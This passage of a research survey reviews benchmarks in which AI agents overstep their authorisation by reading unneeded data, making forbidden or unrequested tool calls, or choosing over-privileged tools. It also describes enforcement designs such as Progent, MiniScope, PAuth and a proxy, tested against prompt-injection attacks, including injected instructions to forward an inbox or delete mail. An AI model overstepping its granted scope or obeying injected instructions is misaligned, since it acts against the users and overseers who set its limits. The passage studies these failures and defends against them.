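Asking is only associated with the lower rate. Agents chose when to ask, and whatever made one ask may also have made it more careful. The simulated user also always replied and knew exactly where the boundary lay, which real users often don't. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent contacted the user, its first question came after its first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats asking as the cause of the lower rate.

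### Tasks revised until agents drifted

A second benchmark produced much higher rates, mostly because its makers designed it to elicit overreach. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean overreach that arises without an attacker, as an agent pursues the user's goal. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 samples, each with a permitted route that is sufficient but laborious and a forbidden route that is attractive. The researchers tested 13 models in 25,207 runs, including some in which four of the models used more elaborate harnesses.

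The benchmark defines an authorisation boundary with four parts, which the studio can illustrate.

| Boundary | Kind of drift | Example at the studio |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads information the task doesn't need | Opens a member's medical note to cancel a class |
| Tool | Uses a capability beyond those permitted | Uses an administrator's function to cancel |
| Scope | Goes beyond the requested objective | Cancels the spinning class as well |
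| Time | Continues beyond the intended period | Schedules a weekly check after a one-off request |

The temptation to exceed authority usually comes from the response to a permitted call. In one sample, a user asks for a scheduling poll, a link to share, and the winning time once four people have voted. The mock service returns a field recommending a calendar invitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task and then took three unauthorised actions. Its closing message listed the calendar invitations and a saved summary as completed work, so it wasn't concealing anything. It apparently treated the status fields as part of the request.

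The researchers measure success and drift separately. A language model judges success after software has removed the drifting steps from the record. A fixed rule detects drift by checking each tool call against a list of forbidden calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6's row in the main results shows how the two measures relate.

| Measure | Meaning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of runs that deliver what the user asked for | 0.923 |
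| Drift | Share of runs with at least one forbidden call | 0.571 |
| Compliant success | Share of runs that succeed without drift | 0.399 |
| Success given compliance | Share of drift-free runs that succeed | 0.928 |

Out of 1,000 runs at these rates, 923 would succeed, but 524 of those would drift, meaning they would include a forbidden call. Only 399 would succeed without drift. Another 47 runs would drift and fail, and 30 would fail without drifting. A benchmark that counted every success would score the system more than twice as high as one that counted only successes without drift.

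Drift rates also need to be read alongside task success, because a model that makes few useful calls has few chances to make a forbidden one. Llama-4-Maverick had by far the lowest drift rate, 0.029, but its success rate was only 0.269. The more elaborate harnesses also lowered both rates. One that separates planning from execution cut drift for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 0.61 to 0.08, but its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.24. Ministral-3-14B had the highest compliant success score, 0.627, although its task success was middling.

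Across the 13 models, success and drift rose together, with a correlation of 0.86. The six most capable had drift rates between 0.43 and 0.61. AuthorizationBench shows no such correlation across its 24 configurations, perhaps because nearly all of them complete more than 90% of the tasks, so it lacks the weak models that produce much of the correlation among the 13. Even among Cao and colleagues' top six, models with almost equal success rates differed in drift by up to 17 percentage points. Capability seems to create opportunities for drift but not to determine how often a model drifts when it has the opportunity.

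### Were the forbidden steps avoidable?

If a task couldn't be done within its boundary, drift on that task would reflect a flaw in the test. Cao and colleagues checked whether tasks could be done within their boundaries by running eight models four times on each sample. At least one run succeeded without drift on 555 of the 644 tasks they analysed (86.18%). Of the other 89 tasks, 54 were not completed by any model in any run, and 35 were completed only with drift.

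That is good evidence that most of the benchmark's tasks are possible. But one success in as many as 32 attempts is a weak standard, and the average share of compliant successes per task was 33.7%. A human reviewer audited 20 samples and found that only 14 had a properly designed permitted route and only 12 passed all five quality checks. The audit was small, but with flaws in 8 of the 20 samples, small differences between models deserve little weight.

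How the samples were built is a bigger reason for caution. The researchers accepted a sample automatically only if at least two of eight trial runs by two test models drifted. A third model revised samples that failed, for up to three rounds, and people reviewed those that still didn't pass. In the first round, an average of 1.02 of the eight runs drifted, about 13%. Samples that went into a second round averaged 2.01. Of the 648 samples in the final dataset, 568 had needed at least one revision.

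Under the instructions for those revisions, the reviser was to strengthen hints in the tool responses if agents ignored them. If a sample's instruction left too little room for interpretation, the reviser was to add a vague requirement, such as a tone suited to a relationship. Most samples could not simply forbid the action, because a ban would suppress drift. In the poll example, the user also wants the follow-up to suit the team's familiarity and usual style. The most common violation there was looking up the voters' profiles, which some users would regard as doing what they had asked.

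One of the two test models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest drift rate of any model, 0.605. This may be partly because the researchers had selected samples on which it drifted. Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the other test model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a drift rate of only 0.168. Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how common drift is in ordinary deployments.

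### What a prompt can change

A developer's easiest remedy is to tell the agent to do less. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on seven models, using tasks about banking, health, travel and other private matters. The benchmark has 720 requests, and the agent has six tools available for each. Trained annotators marked the smallest set of tools needed to do what the user literally asked.

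The main measure is the number of tools the agent calls divided by the number it needs. The average was 1.72 without an added instruction. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, 1.18, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro the highest, 2.39. The wording of the request affected the ratio most. Agents called almost exactly as many tools as they needed when the request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many when it was vague.

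An agent that omits a needed tool and calls an unnecessary one still scores 1 on the ratio, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues also report the share of needed tools that the agent called. Subtracting this share from the ratio gives the excess calls per needed tool, shown in the last column.

| Added instruction | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list: use only the tools named here | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
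| Explicit scope: perform only the actions requested | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Data minimisation: access only the data necessary | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Stating intent: say what the user wants, then act | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Clarification: ask first if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

With no added instruction, the excess ratio was at least 0.72. Telling agents to minimise data cut it by more than half but also made them miss more of the tools they needed. Stating the user's intent didn't help. With DeepSeek-v3, doing so raised the excess ratio from 1.18 to 1.65 and the share of needed tools called from 0.80 to 0.96, so the model became more active overall.

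This benchmark may understate how well asking for clarification works in practice. It has no second turn in which the user can reply, so an agent that sensibly asks "Which part of your trip?" scores zero for completion. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the simulated user could always answer.

The permission list worked almost perfectly, but someone had to know the right tools in advance. When the researchers added surplus tools to the list, excess calls rose roughly in proportion. Agents tended to use whatever extra access they had, so over-privilege is a practical concern even without an attacker. Code outside the model can also enforce an exact list, so enforcement doesn't have to depend on the prompt.

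Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer a simple model of why agents call too much. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a given tool, c⁺ the cost of calling a tool that isn't needed, and c⁻ the cost of omitting one that is. Calling has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺ and omitting has an expected cost of θc⁻. An agent that minimises expected cost calls the tool when

θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻).

If the penalty for omitting a needed call is nine times the penalty for making an unnecessary one, the threshold is 10%, and the agent will call any tool more likely than that to be needed. With a vague request, more tools exceed the threshold. The researchers don't claim that models actually compute this, and the experiments don't measure the penalties. But the account fits their finding that sampling temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, had no significant effect.

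Agents also reviewed their own plans. On moderate and vague requests, asking four models only to justify each planned call raised the ratio from 2.28 to 2.42. Asking them to remove unjustified calls lowered it to 1.74. Doing both lowered it to 1.68, but also reduced the share of needed tools called from 0.94 to 0.89. Agents can evidently justify most calls, so the improvement comes from the instruction to remove some.

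It is less clear how much of the measured excess would bother users. For "Give me an update on my finances", the benchmark counts only the current account balance as necessary, so checking the savings account is excess. Many people would find an update with only that balance incomplete. Human raters judged 340 excess calls from the experiment and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For precise requests, the unwanted share was 93.3%, but that figure is based on only 30 calls.

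### Choosing the more powerful tool

An agent can also overreach with a single call if it picks a more powerful tool than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench to measure this and tested 11 models on it. The benchmark's 544 scenarios cover eight domains and five types of risk. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with higher privileges. Any of the six can complete the task, so an agent never needs the stronger ones.

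Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) summarise the result in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*: 6 of the 11 chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. They suggest that an agent's planning component usually lacks information about how much authority each option would require, so it can't favour the option that needs less.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes an experiment on that idea with the same 544 scenarios. In one condition, each tool's description ends with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. For example, in one personnel scenario, the standard tools, which go through the normal workflow with validation and an audit log, are labeled "write" with a cost of 3 or 4. The risky tools are labeled "administer" with a cost of 8 or 9.

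In the experiment's main setting, the first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and later calls succeed. The risky tools always work. An agent that switches to a risky tool after one failure may be reacting to the error rather than showing an initial preference for more power. A control in which every tool works the first time separates these explanations. Better retry rules would help with reactions to errors but not with an initial preference for the stronger tool.

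Agents sometimes have a plausible reason for choosing the broader tool. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of excessive privilege under ordinary conditions, found that when a request involved several items, models chose a tool that acts across many resources, although they could have used a narrow tool repeatedly. They also chose a stronger tool to get an optional feature that the narrower one lacked. At the studio, if a member asked to cancel two classes, an agent might use a function that cancels bookings in bulk, although two ordinary calls would do.

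### From test rates to ordinary use

Zhang, Li and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overreach in one of them. Their experiment supports this only for tasks like those in the benchmark. For ordinary use, the calculation is

overall rate = Σ (share of tasks in situation i × overreach rate in situation i).

The experiments estimate how often agents overreach in situations chosen because they invite it, but not how often such situations arise in a user's tasks. If 2% of the tasks contained a comparable temptation, and the agent overreached in 19.2% of those and never otherwise, it would overreach in about 4 of every 1,000 tasks. If half the tasks contained one, it would overreach in 96 of every 1,000. These shares are invented to show how much the overall rate depends on how common such situations are.

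The sandboxes also allow actions that a deployed system might block. For example, a read-only token would prevent a cancellation even if the model attempted one. The experiments measure whether the agent holds back when a call would succeed, which matters because tokens often permit more than the task needs.

Other limits could make the test rates too low. AuthorizationBench stops each run after about five minutes or 35 turns, so it can't show failures that develop over days or across repeated sessions. Its source cases are public and in English, and people may never notice or report less obvious failures. The drift benchmark detects only the forbidden calls on its list. No simple adjustment would therefore convert any of these percentages into a rate for ordinary use.

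The benchmarks also cannot be ranked by their rates, because they define the limits of an agent's authority differently. AuthorizationBench bases them on cases in which someone had objected to an action. OverAct uses the user's literal words. The drift benchmark relies partly on unstated professional norms, including a rule that an agent should confirm high-risk actions even if nobody has forbidden them. Comparing two models or two prompts within one benchmark is much more reliable.

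Reviewers can agree on what an agent did but disagree about whether it was allowed. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asks an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sends the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer counted these additions as overreach, while the model acting as judge classified them as useful context. The user could have settled the question by telling the AI agent to send only the dates.

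## Controlled experiments: checking each call outside the model

The sandboxes in the previous experiments deliberately let forbidden calls succeed. In a working system, the harness sends every request for the model, so a developer can add ordinary code there to check each tool call against a written policy before sending it. The check gives the same result whether a vague instruction, an injected one or a plain mistake led to the call. Surapani and colleagues connect it with complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access as it happens instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start.

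*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build a harness. It found that these frameworks limit which tools a model can call but don't, by default, authorise the individual calls, so developers have to add that check themselves. With these defaults, an assistant at the fitness studio that had the tool for cancelling bookings could try it on any booking.

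### A policy for one cancellation

A check on an HTTP request can run in five steps.

1. Put the request into a standard form, so that different ways of writing one address lead to the same record.
2. Identify the principal and the task. The harness or platform has to supply this information, because a model that could name its own task could also choose its own policy.
3. Match the method, path and arguments against the rules, taking rules that forbid before rules that allow.
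4. Allow the call, deny it, or hold it and ask a person. If no rule matches, deny it.
5. For an allowed call, attach a credential that permits as little as possible and forward the request.

Suppose the assistant has already listed the bookings and found the Thursday yoga class. The policy for the rest of the task could be this short:

```
Principal: the member     Task: "Cancel my Thursday class"
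Expires: in 10 minutes

allow   GET      /bookings
allow   DELETE   /bookings/87     once
```

The model makes a tool call to cancel booking 87. The check converts the call to DELETE /bookings/87, finds the policy for this member and task, and matches the request to the second rule, which the assistant has not yet used. The check then attaches a token and forwards the request, and the API deletes the booking.

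The model then tries to cancel Tuesday's spinning class as well, with DELETE /bookings/61. This call matches no rule, so the check returns an error to the model and the API never receives the request. The API would have accepted it. Even if the API had no ownership check and the token worked on all 200 bookings, the policy would let only one cancellation through.

The number 87 is the difficult part because the member never mentioned it and the assistant learned it only by listing the bookings. A person or a system therefore had to write that rule partway through the task.

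Researchers have tried several ways of producing the policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) and *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) each describe a system with the same name as the paper. PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, translates a user's task into expected calls, and CaMeL separates an agent's plan from the data it reads. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes "out-of-band" enforcement, which keeps the policy where the agent can neither read nor change it.

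| Design | Where the policy comes from | What the check works on |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes rules from the user's request and revises them during the task | Tool names and arguments |
| MiniScope | A solver selects OAuth scopes for the agent's plan, and the user approves them | API methods, but not their arguments |
| AgenTRIM | The system filters the agent's tools at each step | The tools available at that step |
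| PAuth | Each API derives the calls it should expect from the user's task | Arguments and the origin of each value |
| CaMeL | The user's request fixes the steps | The flow of data from one call to another |
| Out-of-band enforcement | The data's owner sets a maximum, which the agent's developer can only narrow | The request, and the response before the model receives it |

### Rules that a model writes and a solver checks

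A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Shi and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice requests in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy must then expand to allow reading messages and posting on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so the check blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

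Alice's request and the injected one reach the agent in the same way, as text that a tool returned. Progent doesn't rely on a model to tell them apart. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the test succeeds, the update adds no permissions and takes effect at once. If it fails, somebody has to approve the update, even if it also removes some permissions. The agent therefore can't gain permissions between approvals, even if an attacker has misled the model that writes the updates.

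Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. AgentDojo places malicious instructions in the data that tools return, then records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, while success on users' tasks stayed similar. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every extension of the policy to imitate a user who never reads the prompts.

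Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before it has seen any untrusted text. That policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Having a human review the first policy and every extension cut it to 0%, but the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness. The benefit is smaller for a model that already resists injection, such as Claude Sonnet 4, where Progent cut attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%.

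The 1.0% figure is weak evidence about agents that read more than they need, because Shi and colleagues allowed every non-sensitive, read-only tool in every AgentDojo task. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They reasoned, fairly, that an attacker who controls a hotel's information could mislead a human in the same way. But these attacks exploit the main gap in any check on tool calls. If the task requires booking a hotel, a call that books the wrong one can satisfy every rule.

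A policy written by a model can be wrong. On ASB, most of Progent's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and the policy writer allowed them. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have done better without knowing which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that writing policies by hand is error-prone too, and that malicious text in a tool's response could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver addresses the second objection only if whoever approves extensions reads them. It doesn't address the first, because it compares a new policy with the old one, not with what the user wanted.

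Fixed attacks are also a lenient test, because a real attacker can study the defence and adjust. Shi and colleagues therefore tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. Two added text aimed at the model that updates the policy, and the third used an automated search for effective injections. All three raised attack success only slightly, even with automatic approval. This is encouraging, but the first two each used a single prepared text to try to widen the policy. An attacker could instead look for harmful actions that the policy already allows.

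### Choosing OAuth scopes with a solver

MiniScope keeps OAuth's scopes and automates the choice among them. The agent first submits a plan that lists the API methods it intends to call. The system then selects scopes by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each scope is either chosen (x = 1) or not (x = 0):

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call.

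Zhu and colleagues weight each scope by the number of API methods it permits. At the studio, cancelling a class takes bookings.read, which permits one operation, and bookings.write, which permits two, so the pair has a total weight of 3. The solver would choose this pair over a hypothetical scope for all five operations, which would have a weight of 5. Under this weighting, deleting a booking counts no more than reading the timetable, although a developer can substitute other weights. Sets of scopes can still tie, as Xu found in real catalogues.

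The user then approves any scopes that the agent doesn't already have. MiniScope stores the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token, which the services don't accept. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it against the approved scopes and attaches the real credential if the call passes. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan includes the deletion, so the user sees a request for permission to send and delete messages, and can refuse.

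Zhu and colleagues tested how well scopes were selected but did not test resistance to attacks. They generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and lists of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the minimal sufficient set in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. The solver added 1–6% to the running time. For requests that spanned several applications, a run took 4.91 seconds without any check, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.50 with a language model choosing the scopes. These times exclude the wait for the user's approval.

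The same solver found excess permissions in six of nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors, the built-in links from those assistants to outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permitted 50 methods, although scopes permitting 32 would have covered the actions it offered.

MiniScope would not prevent the spinning class from being cancelled, because the bookings.write permission covers every cancellation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't stop an agent from using an approved tool with different arguments. They chose this level of permission because users might approve everything without reading if they had to decide about each record.

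### Filtering tools and fixing the plan

A check can also remove tools before the model can call them. Betser and colleagues describe two opposite failures that this filtering has to balance. An agent can keep permissions it doesn't need, or fail to use a tool the task requires. AgenTRIM adjusts the set of tools at each step, because a tool needed for the last step may only add risk during the first.

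Shi and colleagues compared Progent with several other defences on AgentDojo. In one of them, a model chooses the necessary tools once, before the agent starts, and removes the rest. With this cruder filter, more attacks succeeded than with Progent, and the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks. A filter on tool names either allows every use of a tool or blocks them all. If it removes the cancellation tool, the member can't cancel anything, and if it leaves the tool in, the model can call it for booking 61.

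*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent write its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data, and that each step have access only to the tool it needs. A malicious class description then can't add a cancellation to the plan, but it can still corrupt the content of a planned step. In the paper's example, an agent plans to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the web page can't make the agent send a second email, but can put malicious text into the planned one.

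CaMeL addresses this remaining problem by tracking data as well. According to Shi and colleagues, it extracts the sequence of steps and the movement of data from the user's trusted request, so untrusted text cannot change the order of the program's steps. Millstone and colleagues add that permissions travel with the values. For example, an address from a stranger's email could carry a restriction that keeps it out of a payment's recipient field. Developers have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL also lowers task success. Some loss seems hard to avoid, because some requests, such as "Do what Alice's email asks", have no plan until the agent has read something.

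### Calls that carry proof of their origin

PAuth moves the check to the API. The user's task goes to every service involved, and each service uses a language model to translate it into a symbolic description of the call it should receive. Sharma and colleagues call this description a slice. For the earlier request to pay a quarter of a Citibank balance, here from an account at Chase, the Chase slice would be a transfer of

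Citi.getBalance(user) / 4

from the user's Chase account to the Citibank account. Chase doesn't know the balance and has no reason to believe the agent about it. Citibank therefore returns the balance in an envelope, a data structure that records how the value arose and carries Citibank's signature. The agent passes the envelope on. Chase verifies the signature, does the division and accepts a payment only if the amount and recipient both match. Otherwise it asks the user.

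This design can express a limit that none of the OAuth scopes discussed earlier could, and the runtime comparison doesn't use a model. But it needs more cooperation than the other designs, because both banks have to support PAuth, run a language model and receive the user's task.

Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo with shopping tasks to build a benchmark of 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls. They made the adversarial calls by changing arguments, substituting tools or skipping a condition, such as a budget limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. They also report that four models translated every AgentDojo case without error.

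Zero errors in 100 tasks is a good result, but if the tasks were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. Only 26 of the tasks need five or more tool calls, and Sharma and colleagues expect that longer tasks may produce translation errors. The 634 calls also test the comparison more than the translation, because an altered amount is easy to reject when the slice is right.

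### Checking what comes back

The checks so far mostly examine the request, but an allowed request can still return too much data, as with the medical note in a member's record.

Millstone and colleagues put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the API, and it applies a policy to both calls and responses. The proxy can deny a call, hold it for a decision, or narrow it by adding a filter or a record limit. Before the model receives a response, the proxy removes forbidden records and fields and masks patterns such as passwords. The data owner's policy sets the maximum access, and the developer of a particular agent can only reduce it. The researchers work for the software company Redpanda Data, and their prototype is a simplified version of the company's own system.

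They tested the proxy with simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software problems, and ServiceNow, which handles office and IT requests. The experiment used 71 tasks and four agent models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini), for a total of 3,621 runs across all conditions. In the main comparison, every agent's prompt contained the same six rules about data, and half of the runs also went through the proxy.

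| Share of runs in which | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The final answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these three failures happened | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did the requested job | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did permitted work without a leak or other failure | 22.0% | 58.9% |

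The prompt rules mainly affected the agents' final answers. Without the rules, 27.5% of final answers contained an exact protected value, compared with 3.7% with them. Protected data still reached the model about as often (55.1% without rules, 52.1% with them). A second model that reviewed the agent's answers could not prevent this either, because it acted only after the data had arrived and any change had taken effect. When this reviewer replaced the proxy, 58.6% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had at least one of the three failures.

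The fall in completed jobs, from 79.1% to 60.9%, does not measure how often the proxy wrongly denied requests, because the policy was supposed to stop or hold the requested work in 12 of the 71 tasks. No agent behind the proxy completed any of those 12. These tasks can explain at most 17 of the 18 percentage points, so the proxy probably also interfered with a little work that should have gone through. Only five tasks were supposed to pass unchanged, and agents completed them in 90.0% of runs. Millstone and colleagues say that five tasks are too few to show how often the system would wrongly block ordinary requests, and they did not measure the delay it adds.

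In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played the attacker, talking to the agent for up to 15 turns and adapting its approach after each reply. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it. The attacking model had no information about the policy, so this doesn't show how the system would fare against someone who had studied the policy.

Some leaks got past the proxy even though it worked correctly. Across all runs with the full system, four final answers contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked it out from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual address format. In another run, an agent learned about a hidden field by filtering on it and reporting how many records matched. Every call was allowed, and the calls revealed something only in combination. Query limits or rounded counts might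 help, but the researchers tested neither.

### The price of a wrong denial

A check that stops nearly every attack can still be useless if it also stops ordinary work. Suppose it wrongly denies a fraction p of legitimate calls, the denials are independent, and any denial ends the task. A task with n calls then finishes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and the task needs 30 calls, that probability is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

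| Legitimate calls wrongly denied | 5-call tasks finished | 30-call tasks finished | 100-call tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 95.1% | 74.0% | 36.6% |
| 3% | 85.9% | 40.1% | 4.8% |

For an agent to finish 95% of 30-call tasks, the check could wrongly deny only about one in 600 legitimate calls. None of the experiments above measured wrong denials per call precisely enough to confirm that a system meets this standard. The benchmarks mostly report completed tasks, and many of those tasks are short.

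Both assumptions make the table pessimistic. Wrong denials tend to cluster in a few tasks, because a policy that omits a necessary tool will deny every call to it. Agents can also recover from some denials. If half of the wrong denials at the 1% rate did no lasting harm, 86% of the 30-call tasks would finish.

When Progent denies a call, it returns an error that explains the denial and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent recover from a mistaken denial, but it also encourages the agent to look for ways around a correct one, so the policy has to cover those alternatives as well.

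### Asking a person

Holding a doubtful call for a person to review avoids some of these failures but interrupts the user. Zhu and colleagues found four approaches to confirmation in use in late 2025. Claude prompted users to confirm every call to tools they had connected themselves, and showed the arguments. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, prompted users only for high-risk actions such as network access. The built-in connectors of ChatGPT and Claude prompted users once, when they linked an account. Developers who built their own agents often had no confirmation step.

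The number of confirmation prompts depends heavily on what the system asks about. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, about 500 requests, with several types of user. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, or about 90 to 300 times. One simulated user, played by a language model with security-aware instructions, would have faced four times as many prompts if the system had asked about each API method separately. In the Progent experiments, 6% of policy updates needed approval, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts updates, not requests.

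Tests with simulated users can measure how often a system would interrupt people, but not whether people would read the prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Users may have approved them out of habit, or most of the prompts may have been harmless and therefore right to approve. These explanations are hard to separate because a stream of harmless prompts creates the habit.

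An approver can get little practice at saying no when most prompts are false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, ten of them malicious, and the check holds all ten along with 1% of the rest. The approver sees about 1,010 prompts, of which about 1,000 are false alarms. Someone who approves 93% of prompts without reading them would let about nine of the ten malicious calls through. A check that stops nearly every malicious call in a benchmark where held calls are denied automatically could therefore let most of them through when a tired person reviews the held calls.

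The content of the approval prompt also matters. A request for permission to send and delete email may alert a user who asked for neither, but it doesn't help the user spot a wrong recipient. Millstone and colleagues recommend that each approval apply to one exact request, with every relevant argument fixed, so that an agent can't get approval for one call and then send another, but their experiment did not test this. They also recommend that an organisation treat a growing number of held calls as a reason to revise the policy, before approvers start approving everything without checking.

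### Showing the agent what authority costs

An agent that first chose less powerful actions would trigger fewer denials and prompts. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a scheme that gives the agent's planning component a price for each option. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can rent more from a budget that refills over time. Each extra permission expires automatically, and the agent can return it early to save some of the budget.

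The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price also rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that its organisation never allows. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data and being able to change or send something outside. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent has already held in the current session, the multiplier is

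1 / (1 − φ).

This equals 1.5 when the agent has held one of the three and 3 when it has held two. The system always refuses the third. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* uses simpler tool labels, which give each tool a fixed cost regardless of what the agent already holds.

The hard limit could block ordinary tasks. If the studio classed members' bookings as sensitive, an assistant that read an outside instructor's class description and then listed the user's bookings could no longer cancel anything in that session. The owner would have to classify bookings as less sensitive or split the task between sessions.

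Parkinson and colleagues have proposed the scheme but not tested it. Earlier versions for human employees relied on people wanting to save their budget, partly because overspending could lead to an audit. A language model has no such reason to save unless its developer gives it one, so the proposed scheme uses separate software to enforce the budget, even if the agent ignores the prices.

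## Field trials: agents that scan and test live APIs

The experiments above ran on mock services, so a forbidden call harmed nobody. An agent that tests a live API deliberately sends requests the API should refuse, so it could cancel a real booking or open a real medical note. Much of the testing method predates language models and comes from tools developers use to find ordinary bugs in their own APIs.

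### From an API description to a sequence of requests

An automated tester would approach the fitness studio's API in four steps.

1. Read the OpenAPI description and list the five operations with their parameters.
2. Work out which operation supplies a value that another one needs. DELETE /bookings/{id} needs a booking number, and POST /bookings returns one.
3. Send the calls in an order that satisfies these dependencies, for example by making a booking and then cancelling it.
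4. Judge each response. Status codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean that the API rejects the request as the caller's mistake, and those in the 500s mean that the server itself failed.

RESTler, a fuzzer from Microsoft Research, made the middle two steps well known. A fuzzer is a program that sends many varied, often malformed inputs to try to cause a failure. If it invents booking numbers, it will mostly get "not found" errors, but it can reach the code that handles existing bookings by using a number from an earlier response.

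The fourth step is the weak one. Most of these tools looked for server failures because those are easy to count. But if the studio's API let somebody book a class that ended yesterday, it would return a success code, and a tool that counts failures would miss the bug.

### What language models add

Language models help first with rules that an API's description gives only in prose. For example, the area calculation in Ohsome, a mapping API, requires exactly one of three kinds of boundary (boxes, circles or polygons). Older tools often send two or none, and the server returns an error message that states the rule. For *LlamaRestTest*, Kim, Sinha and Orso (2025) trained one small model to work out such rules from the descriptions and error messages, and another to supply realistic values.

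The researchers tested the tool on 12 real services. The first model found 12 of 17 known dependencies between parameters. The second produced valid inputs 72% of the time, compared with 23% for the same model without the extra training. The complete tool triggered 204 server failures, while RESTler and three other tools triggered between 130 and 160 each. The tests reached less of the services' code when the researchers stopped the tool from analysing error messages.

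*RESTifAI* (Kogler, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for bugs that are less obvious than server failures. The tool builds a sequence of valid calls for each operation, then replaces valid values with invalid ones and checks that the API rejects them. On Ohsome, it completed a valid call for 128 of 134 operations, while AutoRestTest, which also uses a language model, did so for 33. AutoRestTest found far more server failures on two other services (83 to none and 41 to none), so the two methods are better seen as complements.

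The researchers also tried RESTifAI on two services at a hotel-software company where some of them work. Of 212 generated tests, 70 failed. Experts attributed 13 of the failures to bugs and 18 to possible improvements in the services. The other 39 tests were wrong, often because the API's description left out a business rule. In one of the bugs, an API accepted a date range that ended before it began and returned a success code.

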